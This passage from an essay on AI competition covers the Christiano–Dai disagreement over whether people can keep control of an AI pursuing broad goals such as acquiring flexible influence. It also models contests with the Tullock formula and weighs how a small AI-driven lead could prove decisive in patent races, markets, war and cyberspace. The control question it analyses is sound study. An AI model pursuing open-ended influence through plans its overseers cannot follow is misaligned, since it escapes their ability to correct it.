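Christiano replied that people could give the AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control, without understanding every step. Dai thought this mixed up two kinds of AI. In Christiano's earlier writing, the AI followed much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and Dai suspected him of relying on narrow wishes to argue for safety and on broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step towards building the more capable one. Their disagreement depends on whether people can keep control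 of an AI whose plans they don't fully understand. If they can't, B has to choose between controlling its AI and keeping up.

### Contests that a small lead can decide

When a single contest settles the outcome, a level effect can be enough for A to dominate. Economists often model contests with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If a and b are the rivals' strengths, then

A's chance of winning = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

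where m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If A is 20% stronger, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 71% when m is 5 and 97% when m is 20.

Patent races can fall anywhere in this range. If a discovery depends mostly on luck, A's 20% advantage in research barely improves its odds. If the discovery requires a known amount of work that would take B ten years, A finishes in eight years and four months and wins every time. A market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller works the same way.

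A level effect can decide the contest only if the contest also takes place while B is still waiting and B can't reverse the result later. The rivals must start nearly equal too, since a 20% gain isn't enough for A to overtake a rival that started 30% ahead. If similar contests recur every year, B loses only those held before it adopts, unless the prizes make A stronger in later ones.

War is the most serious case. Bengio and colleagues note that peace between two nuclear powers is stable while each can destroy the other, but may not last if one finds a way to attack without risking its own destruction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a state could use very rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who fear this might strike first. It also notes that better defences and the spread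 of technology could preserve the balance.

A 20% gain in output would rarely be decisive on its own between nuclear powers. A missile defence that stops 99 of 100 warheads still lets one through, so an attacker needs to be almost certain of stopping them all. A small lead is more dangerous in cyberspace, where being first to find a critical flaw may be decisive. B could respond by using closely guarded agents for cyber defence while still holding back in the rest of its economy.
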